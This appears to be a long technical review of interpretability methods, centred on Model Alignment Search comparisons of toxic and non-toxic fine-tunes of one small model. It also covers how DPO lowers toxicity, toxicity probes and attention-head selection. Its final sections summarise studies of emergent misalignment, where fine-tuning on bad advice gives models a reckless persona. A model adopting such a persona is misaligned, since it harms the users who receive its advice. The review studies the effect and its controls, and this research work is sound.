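This happened in Grant's two-layer transformers, where exchanging hidden states at a single position gave the predicted result in only 8.7% of trials. Earlier work had shown that these transformers solve the task again at each step instead of keeping a running count. Exchanges at the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any processing, succeeded in 96.1% of trials. These exchanges changed how much a single token adds to the count, so they did not depend on the model storing a running count.

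Stepwise MAS addresses this by applying the same exchange, with the same rotations, at every position from the start of the sequence to a chosen point. The model then continues from that point with no further exchanges. If the source sequence is longer than the target, the researcher has to pad the target so that every source vector has a partner. Grant pads with response tokens.

Grant used this stepwise form for language models. It suits them because, as the cache experiments showed, much of what fine-tuning changes may be at earlier positions. But a stepwise swap transfers much more than a swap at one position. If the aligned subspace includes every dimension, the target's upper layers receive only rotated source activations for the whole passage, as in a composite network. A successful stepwise swap of a wide subspace is therefore weak evidence that the models share a specific mechanism.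 Comparing scores at several subspace widths, and with swaps at only a few positions, would show how much of the transfer a small subspace can support.

### A model that researchers can record but not alter

MAS normally needs to insert activations into both models, but sometimes a researcher can record one model's activations and cannot change them. Grant has biological brains in mind, and the same problem would arise if a developer gave outsiders recordings of a model's activations without letting them run modified versions.

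In that case, only two of the four orderings give a training signal, those with the accessible model as the target. Grant found that the resulting rotations transferred information poorly into the other model. The training objective did not require them to write to the parts of that model that affect its behaviour.

The counterfactual latent loss replaces the missing signal with a recording. Suppose a swap should give the inaccessible model a count of three while it is still reading tokens. The researcher searches the existing recordings for a moment when the model really had counted three tokens and was still reading. The activation at that moment is the counterfactual latent vector. The loss measures how far the swapped activation is from it:

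latent loss = ½ × (distance between the two vectors)² − ½ × (cosine between them)

In the earlier example, the exchange should give model B the state (3, 2). If the recordings contain that state and the swap reproduces it exactly, the distance is 0, the cosine is 1 and the loss is −0.5. If the rotation is wrong and produces (1, 2), the squared distance is 4, the cosine is about 0.87 and the loss is about 1.57. Gradient descent can use this difference to correct the rotation without ever inserting anything into B. The total loss is a weighted mixture:

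total loss = λ × latent loss + (1 − λ) × behavioural loss

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and the researcher has to choose it.

Grant tested this on fully accessible networks, treating one as inaccessible. In the direction without access, the combined loss did better than both stitching trained on behaviour and a rotation trained only to match recorded vectors. In the accessible direction, it did as well as ordinary MAS. Grant had to alter the "inaccessible" network afterwards to check the result, so nobody can verify that the rotation works for a truly inaccessible model. The method also needs labels for the recordings, which are easy to get for a count but much harder for toxicity.

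The latent loss is useful even when both models are accessible. An exchange combines part of one activation with part of another, and the result may be unlike anything the target model produces by itself. Grant and colleagues added the latent loss to DAS in a language model with 7 billion parameters. With a small weight on this loss, the swapped activations as a group were closer to natural ones, and IIA stayed the same or improved slightly.

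They also tried a version that compares only the aligned subspaces, on artificial data with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Training DAS on the latent loss alone reduced the distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was above 0.99 either way. When they learned a rotation on one group of classes and tested it on another, the rotations trained with the latent loss transferred better. Across all runs, smaller distances tended to go with higher scores on the new group. It is still unclear whether this carries over to language models, where the meaningful dimensions are not known in advance.

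### Settings and held-out data

Grant's settings for the small networks are a reasonable starting point:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training swaps | 10,000 |
| Swaps for validation and testing | 1,000 |
| Passes through the training data | 1,000 |
| Swaps per update | 512 for each ordering |
| Learning rate | 0.001, with the Adam optimiser |
| Width of the aligned subspace | The better of 16 and 32, usually out of 128 dimensions |
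| Version kept | The one with the best validation score |

Exchanging too few dimensions leaves some of the old information in the target, while exchanging too many amounts to swapping the whole activation. The simplest approach is to train separate rotations at several widths (numbers of exchanged dimensions) and report how the score changes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns the width instead. It uses a soft mask to set how much of each dimension is exchanged, then gradually hardens the mask during training. This avoids a manual search, but a curve of scores against width is still worth publishing because it shows whether success depends on exchanging most of the activation.

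Rotations become a problem at the size of language models because a rotation of d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 adjustable numbers. That is 8,128 for a vector of 128 numbers but about 8.4 million for one of 4,096. Grant therefore also describes a version that learns only the directions in the aligned subspace, using the Gram–Schmidt process to keep them perpendicular. For 32 directions in 4,096 dimensions, it learns about 131,000 numbers. In the two-number example, the only direction that matters in model A is (0.6, 0.8). Raising the count from 3 to 5 means adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 3), which gives (2.2, 4.6) as before, without using the second row of the rotation.

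A large enough search can find a rotation that works by chance. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to frozen networks with random weights, which did no better than guessing at their task. DAS could not raise the IIA of small networks, but it did raise the IIA when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A random network of the same size is therefore a useful baseline.

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) tests maps on 110 pairs of language models and attributes the maps' failure in new domains to the data used to fit them. For a toxicity comparison, researchers should therefore fit rotations on the full range of prompts they intend to test, including harmless ones.

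Held-out swaps should also use prompts that did not appear in training. A researcher can form a million source–target pairs from 1,000 recordings of each model. If the researcher forms the pairs first and then splits them at random, the test pairs will be new, but nearly all the recordings in them will have appeared in training. It is safer to split the prompts into training, validation and test groups first, and then form pairs within each group. The researcher can use the validation group to choose the width, the layer and the version to keep, then compute the final IIA on the test group once those choices are fixed.

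## A worked case: toxic and non-toxic fine-tunes of one small model

Grant used Model Alignment Search (MAS) to compare sibling models fine-tuned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, some on toxic text and some on non-toxic text. Information transferred better between toxic models than between toxic and non-toxic ones. The toxic models may share a mechanism for toxicity, but the experiment would give the same result if they simply wrote more predictable text.

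### Training the models

Grant combined the training portions of three datasets: Jigsaw's 2018 collection of online comments, *ToxicChat* and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Using the combined toxicity label described earlier, which also covers jailbreak attempts and less preferred answers, Grant removed texts at random from the larger class until both classes were the same size, then trained three models on each class with different random seeds. The settings were:

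| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights trained | All |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 |
| Examples per step | 128 |
| Steps | 10,000 |
| Maximum length of an example | 128 tokens |

This comes to 1.28 million examples per model, counting repeats. Grant does not give the size of the combined dataset, but most of it was probably preference data. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 training pairs, while Jigsaw's 2018 dataset has about 16,000 comments with any toxicity label. Lin and colleagues set aside half of *ToxicChat* for testing, which leaves about 360 toxic messages for training. If Grant used all of this data, roughly nine in ten "toxic" examples were answers that someone liked less than the alternative. Kumar and colleagues' check of HH-RLHF suggests that most of those answers were harmless.

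The length limit may have weakened the contrast between the classes further. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair usually differ only in the final answer. If Grant cut texts off at 128 tokens, many pairs would have lost that answer, and the toxic and non-toxic models would have trained on identical text from those pairs.

Grant's account of the experiment includes no toxicity scores for the six models, so we don't know how abusive the toxic models became or whether the non-toxic ones became less toxic than their parent model. The parent already produced a fair amount of toxic text in Kini and colleagues' tests.

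### From prompts to a score

The comparison of two models has six steps:

1. Grant takes 32-token prompts from the test portions of the same datasets, with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic ones. Every model gets both kinds.
2. Each model continues the prompts by 64 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. Grant saves the text and the model's activations, which gives 1,000 recordings per model.
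3. Grant picks one recording from each model at random, and a random stopping point between positions 10 and 54 of a 64-token sequence. Repeating this gives 10,000 swaps.
4. Both models process their own texts up to the stopping point. Grant then exchanges the aligned subspace at every position up to that point.
5. After the stopping point, the target model reads the source's text instead of its own and predicts each next token. Training adjusts the rotations to make the source's tokens more likely.
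6. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tokens that the target predicts correctly. As in the number tasks, Grant reports the lowest of the four orderings.

Suppose the source model was continuing a complaint about a neighbour, and the target model was continuing a question about baking bread. After the swap, the target should continue the complaint, which requires the topic, the grammar of the unfinished sentence and the writer's tone. Most of the tokens it has to predict would be the same sort of word whether or not the complaint is abusive.

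Most earlier comparisons of parent and child models, such as Sun and colleagues', gave both models the same input. Grant's swaps also transfer every difference between two unrelated texts, so a high IIA shows only that one model can use much of the other's information about a text.

The paper omits two relevant details: the layer at which Grant made the swaps and the width of the aligned subspace. If the subspace was narrow, success would mean that a small part of each model's activity carries most of what determines its next words. If it covered nearly the whole activation, the method would be close to model stitching, which can succeed between models that have little in common. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith and colleagues (2025) successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and stitching even worked with clustered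 random noise. Grant's requirement that swaps work in both directions makes such false matches less likely, but knowing the width would help readers judge how much less.

It's also unclear whether the swaps covered the prompt. A prompt and its continuation total 96 tokens, but the stopping points come from sequences of 64. If the swaps covered only the continuation, the target could still attend to its own prompt about bread, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to how similar the models are.

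### What Grant found

Toxic models had a higher IIA with one another than with non-toxic models. Non-toxic models' IIA with one another did not differ significantly from their IIA with toxic models. Grant plots these scores but does not state their values in the text.

Toxicity is a reasonable explanation for the asymmetry. Toxic training may have given the three toxic models something in common that their siblings lack. Ordinary text is varied, so non-toxic training may not have added any comparable shared behaviour. The experiment also has strengths. All the models come from one parent, and both classes went through the same training procedure. Balancing the classes should have prevented one from having many more examples than the other. Every model received the same prompts, which included both kinds.

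Grant titles the section with the claim that MAS "reveals toxicity through model comparisons", but calls the experiment a "proof of principle" in the text, which is more accurate. Grant knew in advance which models had received toxic training and found that the average scores of the two groups differed. To reveal toxicity, the method would have to identify it in a model whose training the researcher did not know. Grant suggests this as a possible application but did not test it.

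There is little other evidence about how to interpret an IIA from a language model. In an earlier version of the paper, Grant compared the input embeddings of a small counting network with those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was prompted to say "seed" as many times as the user said "nut". The IIA was 0.400. Small networks of different types trained on the same counting task scored above 0.99 with one another, and those trained on two versions of the task scored 0.555. The large model could do the task only for counts up to 12. It is hard to say whether 0.400 reflects different representations of number or a poor fit, even though every trial had a definite right answer. Scores on open-ended text are harder to interpret because it has no such answer.

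### Predictable text could produce the same pattern

After a swap, the target reads the source's actual words as it goes along, so it can predict some of the later ones without using anything from the swap. If the source's text says "as a matter of", almost any language model will predict "fact".

Repetition makes the source's output much easier to predict. Suppose the swap covers the first 34 positions, leaving 30 tokens to predict, and the source fills those 30 with the same six-token insult five times. Once the first insult is in the target's context, the target can copy the remaining 24 tokens and score 80% even if the swap transferred nothing.

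Grant always took the most likely next token, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero and makes such loops more likely. DeepSeek recommends running its R1 models at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, where each token is chosen partly by chance, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Fine-tuning may have changed how often the models repeat themselves, perhaps differently in the two classes. Abusive comments are often short and formulaic, so toxic models may well have learned to write more repetitive text. Grant does not report how repetitive either class was.

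Combined with the rule of reporting the lowest ordering, a difference in predictability would produce exactly the asymmetry that Grant found. Suppose every model predicts 80% of the tokens in a toxic model's text and 60% of those in a non-toxic model's text, whichever model is the target. These numbers are invented, but they show how the rule works:

| Models compared | Toxic model as source | Non-toxic model as source | Reported IIA |
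|---|---|---|---|
| Two toxic | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| One toxic, one non-toxic | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two non-toxic | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The toxic models score higher with one another than with the non-toxic models, while the non-toxic models score the same with both groups. But in this example, all pairs of models are equally similar internally.

The low score for a mixed pair might come from a swap within one model rather than between the two. One of the four orderings swaps the non-toxic model's activations into itself. If that ordering scores 0.60, the pair's reported IIA can't exceed 0.60, however well the toxic model's activations transfer.

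Publishing all four scores would therefore take little work and provide a useful test. The important ordering has a toxic model as the source and a non-toxic model as the target. It should score about as high as swaps between toxic models if predictable text explains the result, and lower if toxic models share a mechanism that non-toxic models lack.

### Labels and heavy fine-tuning

Even if predictability does not explain the result, the toxic models may share something other than toxicity. Their training labels were so mixed that the models could resemble one another because they all learned to write bad answers, or to write in the voice of a chatbot's user.

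The fine-tuning was also unusually heavy. Grant's learning rate is about 17 times the 0.00003 that Loos and Eberle used to train all of a model's weights, and five times the rate at which Wang and colleagues' speech-recognition models temporarily collapsed. Different models tolerate different rates, so this does not show that Grant's models broke down. But 10,000 steps at this rate could have changed grammar, general knowledge and the parent model's tendency to reason before answering, as well as toxicity.

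If fine-tuning changed that much, the two classes may have moved different distances from the parent. Three models trained on narrow, repetitive text might stay close together while three trained on varied text drift apart. Toxic pairs would then have higher IIA than both mixed and non-toxic pairs, as Grant found. Swaps with the unmodified parent would help test this, but Grant compared only the fine-tuned models.

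### Six models and fifteen pairs

The six models form 15 pairs, nine of which match a toxic model with a non-toxic one. Running 10,000 swaps per pair can make each pair's score precise, but the sample is still six models.

The pairs are not independent either, because each toxic model belongs to two of the three toxic pairs. Suppose toxic models A and B have an IIA of 0.9 with each other, while C has an IIA of 0.6 with each of them. The average for toxic pairs is 0.7, and one unusual training run has lowered two of the three scores. Error bars that treat the pairs as separate observations would make the result look more certain than it is.

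A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the labels of whole models. There are 20 ways to label three of the six models toxic. For each one, the researcher calculates how much higher the IIA is within the toxic-labeled group than between the groups. If training on toxic text made no difference, the real labels would have a 1 in 20 chance of giving the largest value. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.05, so even a perfect result would only just reach the usual significance threshold. Four models per class would lower the minimum to 1 in 70, and five to 1 in 252.

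The finding about non-toxic models is weaker still. With so few models, a modest difference could easily go undetected, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that non-toxic models are equally similar to both groups.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The first step is to repeat the test without a swap. The target reads its own text up to the stopping point and then the source's text, but keeps its own activations. Its accuracy shows how many tokens it can predict from the words alone. A second baseline swaps a randomly chosen subspace of the same width. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses similar baselines for Distributed Alignment Search, and reports only how far the learned subspace exceeds them. If swaps between toxic models score 0.80 and the baseline is 0.75, the swaps add only 0.05. Swaps in a mixed pair with a score of 0.60 and a baseline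 of 0.45 would add 0.15, despite the lower IIA.

Researchers can also match the texts themselves by discarding continuations that repeat a phrase, then choosing toxic and non-toxic continuations that the target models predict equally well without a swap. Generating text at DeepSeek's recommended temperature would reduce repetition too. It would probably lower scores for both classes, because a target model can't predict every token sampled at random from the source model.

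To test the effect of narrow data, one set of models should be fine-tuned on harmless but formulaic text, such as weather reports, alongside the ordinary neutral fine-tunes. If information also transfers better among these models than between them and the non-toxic models, Grant's pattern can arise without toxicity.

The explanations make different predictions for these tests:

| Test | Shared toxic mechanism | Predictable toxic text |
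|---|---|---|
| Toxic source, non-toxic target | Lower IIA than between toxic models | About the same IIA |
| No swap | Little difference between toxic and non-toxic sources | Higher accuracy for toxic sources |
| Texts matched for predictability | The difference between groups remains | The difference disappears |
| Models trained on weather reports | No similar advantage expected | The same advantage appears |

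Controls like these sometimes overturn a result. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compares five language models by rotating their activations into common coordinates. The models share some structure, but two other apparent findings disappeared under controls. One was a signal that had seemed to predict whether a model's answer was correct.

Paired prompts would test toxicity more directly. The source model could receive the sentence that calls the neighbour a worthless idiot, and the target model the version that calls him forgetful. The researcher would swap a narrow subspace, let the target write freely and score the result for toxicity. If the target becomes abusive but keeps writing about the blocked drive, the subspace carries something more specific than the whole text. Between two toxic models, the swap should work whichever one is the source, and reversing the prompts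 should make the continuation less abusive. The swap should also have less effect when the target is a non-toxic model, since a difference in the prompt alone could make any model more hostile.

A last test would use models that were not used to develop the method. One researcher could train three new toxic models and three new non-toxic ones, and hide their labels from a second researcher. The second would compare each new model with the original six and, by a rule fixed in advance, label it toxic if its average IIA was higher with the toxic models than with the non-toxic ones. Random guessing would get all six right once in 64 attempts on average. Some of the new toxic models should be trained on different abusive text, because otherwise the test might only identify models trained on the same datasets. The new non-toxic group should include a model trained on formulaic text, because if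 the second researcher labels that model toxic, the method is probably detecting predictable writing.

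## What toxicity fine-tuning changes inside, and which changes related models share

Whether Grant's toxic models share a mechanism depends partly on how toxic training changes a network. Two models might develop different mechanisms if training creates something new, but their mechanisms will probably be similar if it only strengthens something already in their parent model. Most of the direct evidence comes from training that makes models less toxic, whereas Grant's training makes them more toxic.

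### Preference training leaves toxic neurons in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how direct preference optimization (DPO) makes GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers, less toxic. They began with the neurons in its perceptrons. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it responds, and a value vector v, which it adds to the residual stream when it does:

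perceptron output = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the perceptron's input vector and mᵢ is the neuron's activation. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers.

Lee and colleagues looked for the neurons that promote toxic text by training a probe on Jigsaw's comments and picking the value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors make swear words or insults more likely. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke extreme toxicity, GPT-2 medium had a toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting one toxic vector from the last layer's activations lowered the score to 0.305.

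DPO lowered toxicity to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. The old and new weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 throughout the network, and the toxic value vectors were still there. Small changes to many earlier neurons added up to a shift in the residual stream, which made the toxic neurons respond less. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and the residual stream is (2, 5). Their dot product is 2, so the neuron responds. If training moves the stream to (−1, 5), the dot product is −1 and the neuron adds almost nothing, even though its weights haven't changed.

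Lee and colleagues also reversed the effect by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10. Toxicity returned to 0.458 and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before, so the DPO model could still produce toxic text. This doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, because amplifying them tenfold might make almost any model more toxic. The training data may also have favoured this explanation, because the toxic examples came from a text generator steered by the same probe. DPO may therefore have acted on the probe's direction more than training on real abuse would.

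### Toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* tested the explanation by disabling the most toxic neurons, and attributed only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, analyze four models more fully and find even lower figures. They set each neuron in the original model to its average activation in the DPO model instead of disabling it. This matches the effect of DPO more closely, because DPO changes the activity of these neurons without switching them off.

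| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | With 256 toxic neurons set to DPO values | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The rest of the effect comes from small changes across the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the perceptron neurons write less in the toxic direction, and the others write more. Yang and colleagues sort those that write less into four groups, by whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training.

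A negative activation reverses the direction of a neuron's contribution. Suppose a value vector points away from toxicity with a strength of 2, and the neuron's activation is −0.10. The neuron then adds 0.20 in the toxic direction. If DPO raises the activation to −0.05, the neuron adds only 0.10. DPO can therefore reduce the toxic contribution of a neuron whose value vector doesn't itself promote toxic words.

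When Yang and colleagues set all four neuron groups to their DPO values, toxicity fell to 0.139 in GPT-2 medium, 0.278 in Llama, 0.260 in Gemma and 0.138 in Mistral. This roughly matches or exceeds DPO's effect in every model. The result is partly due to how the groups were chosen, because they contain only neurons whose toxic contribution fell and exclude those whose contribution rose. The experiment is good evidence that the effect is widespread, but weaker evidence that these four groups are meaningful parts of a mechanism.

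Searching for a few toxic neurons could miss most of the difference between two related models, because that difference can be spread across many neurons. Swapping the residual stream avoids this problem, since the neurons' small contributions add up in the same vector. Even a change involving half the neurons in a network can amount to a shift along one direction. Lee and colleagues found a fairly consistent shift across prompts, so a narrow aligned subspace might be enough to transfer it.

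Yang and colleagues also reproduced the effect using the same average activations for every prompt. By contrast, Sharma and Trivedi found that a fixed average shift hardly changed the behaviour they tested. Reducing toxicity may depend less on the details of each prompt than that behaviour does.

It's unclear how far this applies to training that adds toxicity. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, and both research teams suggest that this keeps the changes small and widespread. Ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks this penalty, so Grant's heavy fine-tuning may have produced larger or more concentrated changes.

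### Models that recognise toxicity

To avoid toxic text, a model may need to recognise toxicity. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models. They gave each model about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, sampled 25 continuations per prompt and scored them with Perspective for six kinds of toxicity, including threats, insults and profanity. They then trained linear probes to predict the toxicity scores from each layer's average activations, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

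For six pre-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the highest correlations were:

| Activations the probe reads | Toxicity the probe predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt | 0.83 |
| Continuation | Prompt | 0.73 |
| Continuation | Continuation | 0.72 |
| Prompt | Most toxic of the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

Information about toxicity was strongest in the first third of the layers and then declined. Context-dependent toxicity, such as identity attacks, peaked somewhat later than sexually explicit language, which often depends on a single word. Lee and colleagues had associated toxicity with later layers, but they were looking for vectors that promote toxic words. Both findings can be right if early layers detect abuse and later layers determine the output words. Swaps at an early layer would then mainly compare how two models detect abuse, and later swaps would also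 compare how they respond to it.

Waldis and colleagues also compared the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of six models. The less toxic models encoded more information about the prompt's toxicity. For toxic prompts, a model's toxicity had a correlation of −0.89 with how well a probe could predict the prompt's toxicity from the model's activations on the continuation.

This correlation has at least two other possible explanations. Instruction-tuned models were less toxic and better at encoding the prompt's toxicity, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between instruction-tuned models and other models. Instruction-tuned models also often write phrases such as "as a helpful assistant". If a model writes them mainly after abusive prompts, a probe can detect an abusive prompt from the model's activations on the polite reply. In that case, the safe response leads to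 the encoding of the prompt's toxicity rather than resulting from it.

Two other results from Waldis and colleagues complicate the pattern. When they compared kinds of toxicity instead of models, stronger encoding correlated with more toxic output (up to 0.81). They also found that DPO made models less toxic while removing information about toxicity, especially in the upper layers. It removed information about prompt length too, so the loss was not specific to toxicity. How strongly a model encodes toxicity therefore does not by itself show whether its output will be toxic.

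The causal evidence is much narrower. Waldis and colleagues took one pre-trained OLMo model and skipped one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 10, where information about toxicity is strong. Skipping a layer raised the average score for the most toxic continuation by a mean of 2.0 points, and skipping layer 7 raised it by 6.2. Profanity rose by up to 16 points. They conclude that information about a prompt's toxicity helps the model write less toxic text.

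But skipping a layer removes everything that layer does, including its processing of grammar and topic, and any disturbance to an early layer might make the model more toxic. Skipping later layers with less information about toxicity would have been a useful comparison. A more direct test would replace the activations on an abusive prompt with those from a harmless rewrite of that prompt and check whether the model continues the abuse.

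### Selecting attention heads by necessity and sufficiency

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the attention heads responsible for toxic text and alter those heads to make a model less toxic. They rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a feature in a head's output, PNS is the probability that the model's text would be toxic with the feature and harmless without it.

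Suppose we could run each of 100 prompts both with and without the feature. The generated text is toxic only with the feature for 30 prompts, toxic either way for 20, and harmless either way for 50. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is then 30%. The 20 do not count because the feature is not necessary for toxicity, and the 50 do not count because it is not sufficient.

Wang and colleagues do not run every prompt both ways. They estimate a lower bound on the PNS from ordinary activations, using a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from the head's output and a summary of the context. A separate network produces the summary by compressing the activations of all the heads. If aᵢ is the head's contribution to the prediction for text i and bᵢ is the context's contribution, each measured from its average, the score is:

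score = Σ (aᵢ² + 2aᵢbᵢ) / (2 × variance of the prediction error)

The bracket equals (aᵢ + bᵢ)² − bᵢ², so a head scores highly if adding it to the context makes the predictions vary more. Causal evidence has to come from changing the heads, because the score is a statistical measure of observed activations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully identify causes in the model.

To decide how to change them, Wang and colleagues built ParaTox, a dataset of paired texts, from 6,514 sentences in ToxiGen and 14,200 in Implicit Hate, two datasets about hateful language. They asked Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to write a toxic and a non-toxic paraphrase of each sentence. It always produced a valid non-toxic version, but it produced a valid toxic one for only 88.4% of the ToxiGen sentences and 99.6% of the Implicit Hate sentences, partly because it sometimes refused.

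ParaTox's paired prompts would be convenient for comparing related models, but they differ in politeness as well as abuse because Wang and colleagues asked for the non-toxic versions to be polite. Free paraphrases may also differ in length from the originals, which makes it harder to match token positions for a swap.

In the main test of head selection, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B continue ToxiGen sentences. For each sentence, they found 256 similar pairs and averaged the difference between the non-toxic and toxic activations. They then added this difference to the output of 36 heads:

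| Heads changed | Pairs | Toxicity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.2499 | – |
| Highest PNS | Matched | 0.1728 | 30.9% |
| Most accurate probes | Matched | 0.2041 | 18.3% |
| Random | Matched | 0.2446 | 2.1% |
| Highest PNS | Shuffled | 0.2482 | 0.7% |

Changing random heads had almost no effect, so the choice of heads matters. The advantage of PNS over probes is less certain because it is 0.031 and these control results have no error ranges. Elsewhere in the paper, the unmodified model's score has a reported spread of ±0.034.

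The shuffled-pair control is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues randomly re-paired the toxic and non-toxic texts, and because the reduction nearly disappeared, they concluded that meaningful pairs are essential. But their formula for this control takes an unweighted average of the differences between paired activations, which is the same however the texts are paired. Suppose two non-toxic texts have activations of 5 and 9, and their toxic partners have 3 and 4. The differences are 2 and 5, with an average of 3.5. After swapping the partners, the differences are 1 and 6, and the average is still 3.5. The main method gives more similar pairs more weight, so shuffling could have some effect there. Even so, something other than the broken pairs may explain the weak result.

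To test whether the PNS heads are necessary for toxic output, Wang and colleagues disabled them. Toxicity fell steadily as they disabled more, and disabling all 36 reduced it by 16.4%. Disabling 36 heads chosen by probes reduced it by only 4.3% and made the model much worse at predicting text. The PNS heads contribute to toxic output but are not strictly necessary for it, since most of the toxicity remains without them.

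Another experiment modestly supports the idea that recognising toxicity helps a model avoid it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 18 heads so that their outputs indicated toxicity more clearly. Without any further change to the activations, the toxicity score fell from 0.2499 to 0.2200. Fine-tuning these heads is a more targeted change than skipping a layer, but the drop is smaller than the spread in the original score.

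These experiments identify heads that researchers can use to reduce toxicity, but they do not show that toxic fine-tuning would act on the same heads. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that training may instead make many small changes elsewhere, which the heads then respond to.

### Siblings trained on similar data

The best evidence on what harmful models fine-tuned from the same parent have in common comes from studies of emergent misalignment. Researchers have fine-tuned one parent model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, then compared the resulting models.

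Soligo and colleagues (2025) argued that misaligned fine-tunes of the same base model converge on the same direction in activation space. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) averaged a misaligned model's activations to extract a direction that could increase or reduce misalignment. Directions from models with different training data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. If the convergence claim holds generally, a direction from one misaligned fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B should suppress misalignment in the others.

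Researchers at OpenAI reached a related conclusion by decomposing activations into sparse features. They found "misaligned persona features", including one associated with toxicity, that change how misaligned a model is. A persona here is a kind of character or speaker the model can imitate. These features would explain how harmful behaviour spreads from one topic to many, since the same kind of speaker might give reckless advice on all of them.

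*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether such a persona exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the differences in activations reflected the described speaker. Nadaf used these differences to find a small subspace for each of four topics. The subspaces for different topics had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

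Nadaf then intervened on this subspace in three ways:

- Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.
- Adding it to the parent, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. A random vector of the same length produced none.
- Removing it from an already fine-tuned model reduced misalignment by only 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 52%.

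The first result is less selective than it looks. The model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on, so the removal may have prevented it from imitating a bad adviser at all. The second result is stronger evidence that the parent already had what it needed to become misaligned. The third shows either that a fine-tuned model can produce the behaviour in other ways or that removing the subspace during generation is less effective.

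Fine-tuning also shifted the activations of the three published sibling models in similar directions. Nadaf scored this similarity at 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Financial training made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely, and medical training did the same for financial questions, though to a smaller extent.

If toxicity works similarly, Grant's toxic siblings may resemble one another because training strengthened a direction they all inherited. That would still be a shared mechanism, but the parent and the non-toxic siblings would have much of it too. Based on Nadaf's result, a researcher could test this by adding the toxic direction to the parent and to a non-toxic sibling and seeing whether both become abusive.

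### Siblings trained on different data

The agreement between siblings weakens when their training data differ more. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on several datasets, including insecure computer code and harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences. They also rewrote some of the advice as code while keeping its content. The average cosines between the directions were:

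| Parent | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

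Format therefore affects the direction even when the content stays the same, so two models with the same parent and similar harmful behaviour need not share a direction. This does not contradict Nadaf, because the three sibling models in that study were all trained on advice.

Li and colleagues also tried using one sibling's direction to repair another. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from its sibling trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

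This increase is surprising because removing an unrelated direction would normally have little effect. It might come from a general disturbance or from something specific to code, so the comparison needs a control with random directions. The direction from the code model may also be less reliable because it is estimated from fewer misaligned answers. Code format reduced misalignment by about half compared with advice format across the models and datasets that Li and colleagues tested.

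Training data also affect which prompts bring out the behaviour. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used the parent model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was only −0.07 for the parents without fine-tuning, so the pattern isn't explained by closer prompts being more likely to produce harmful answers from any model.

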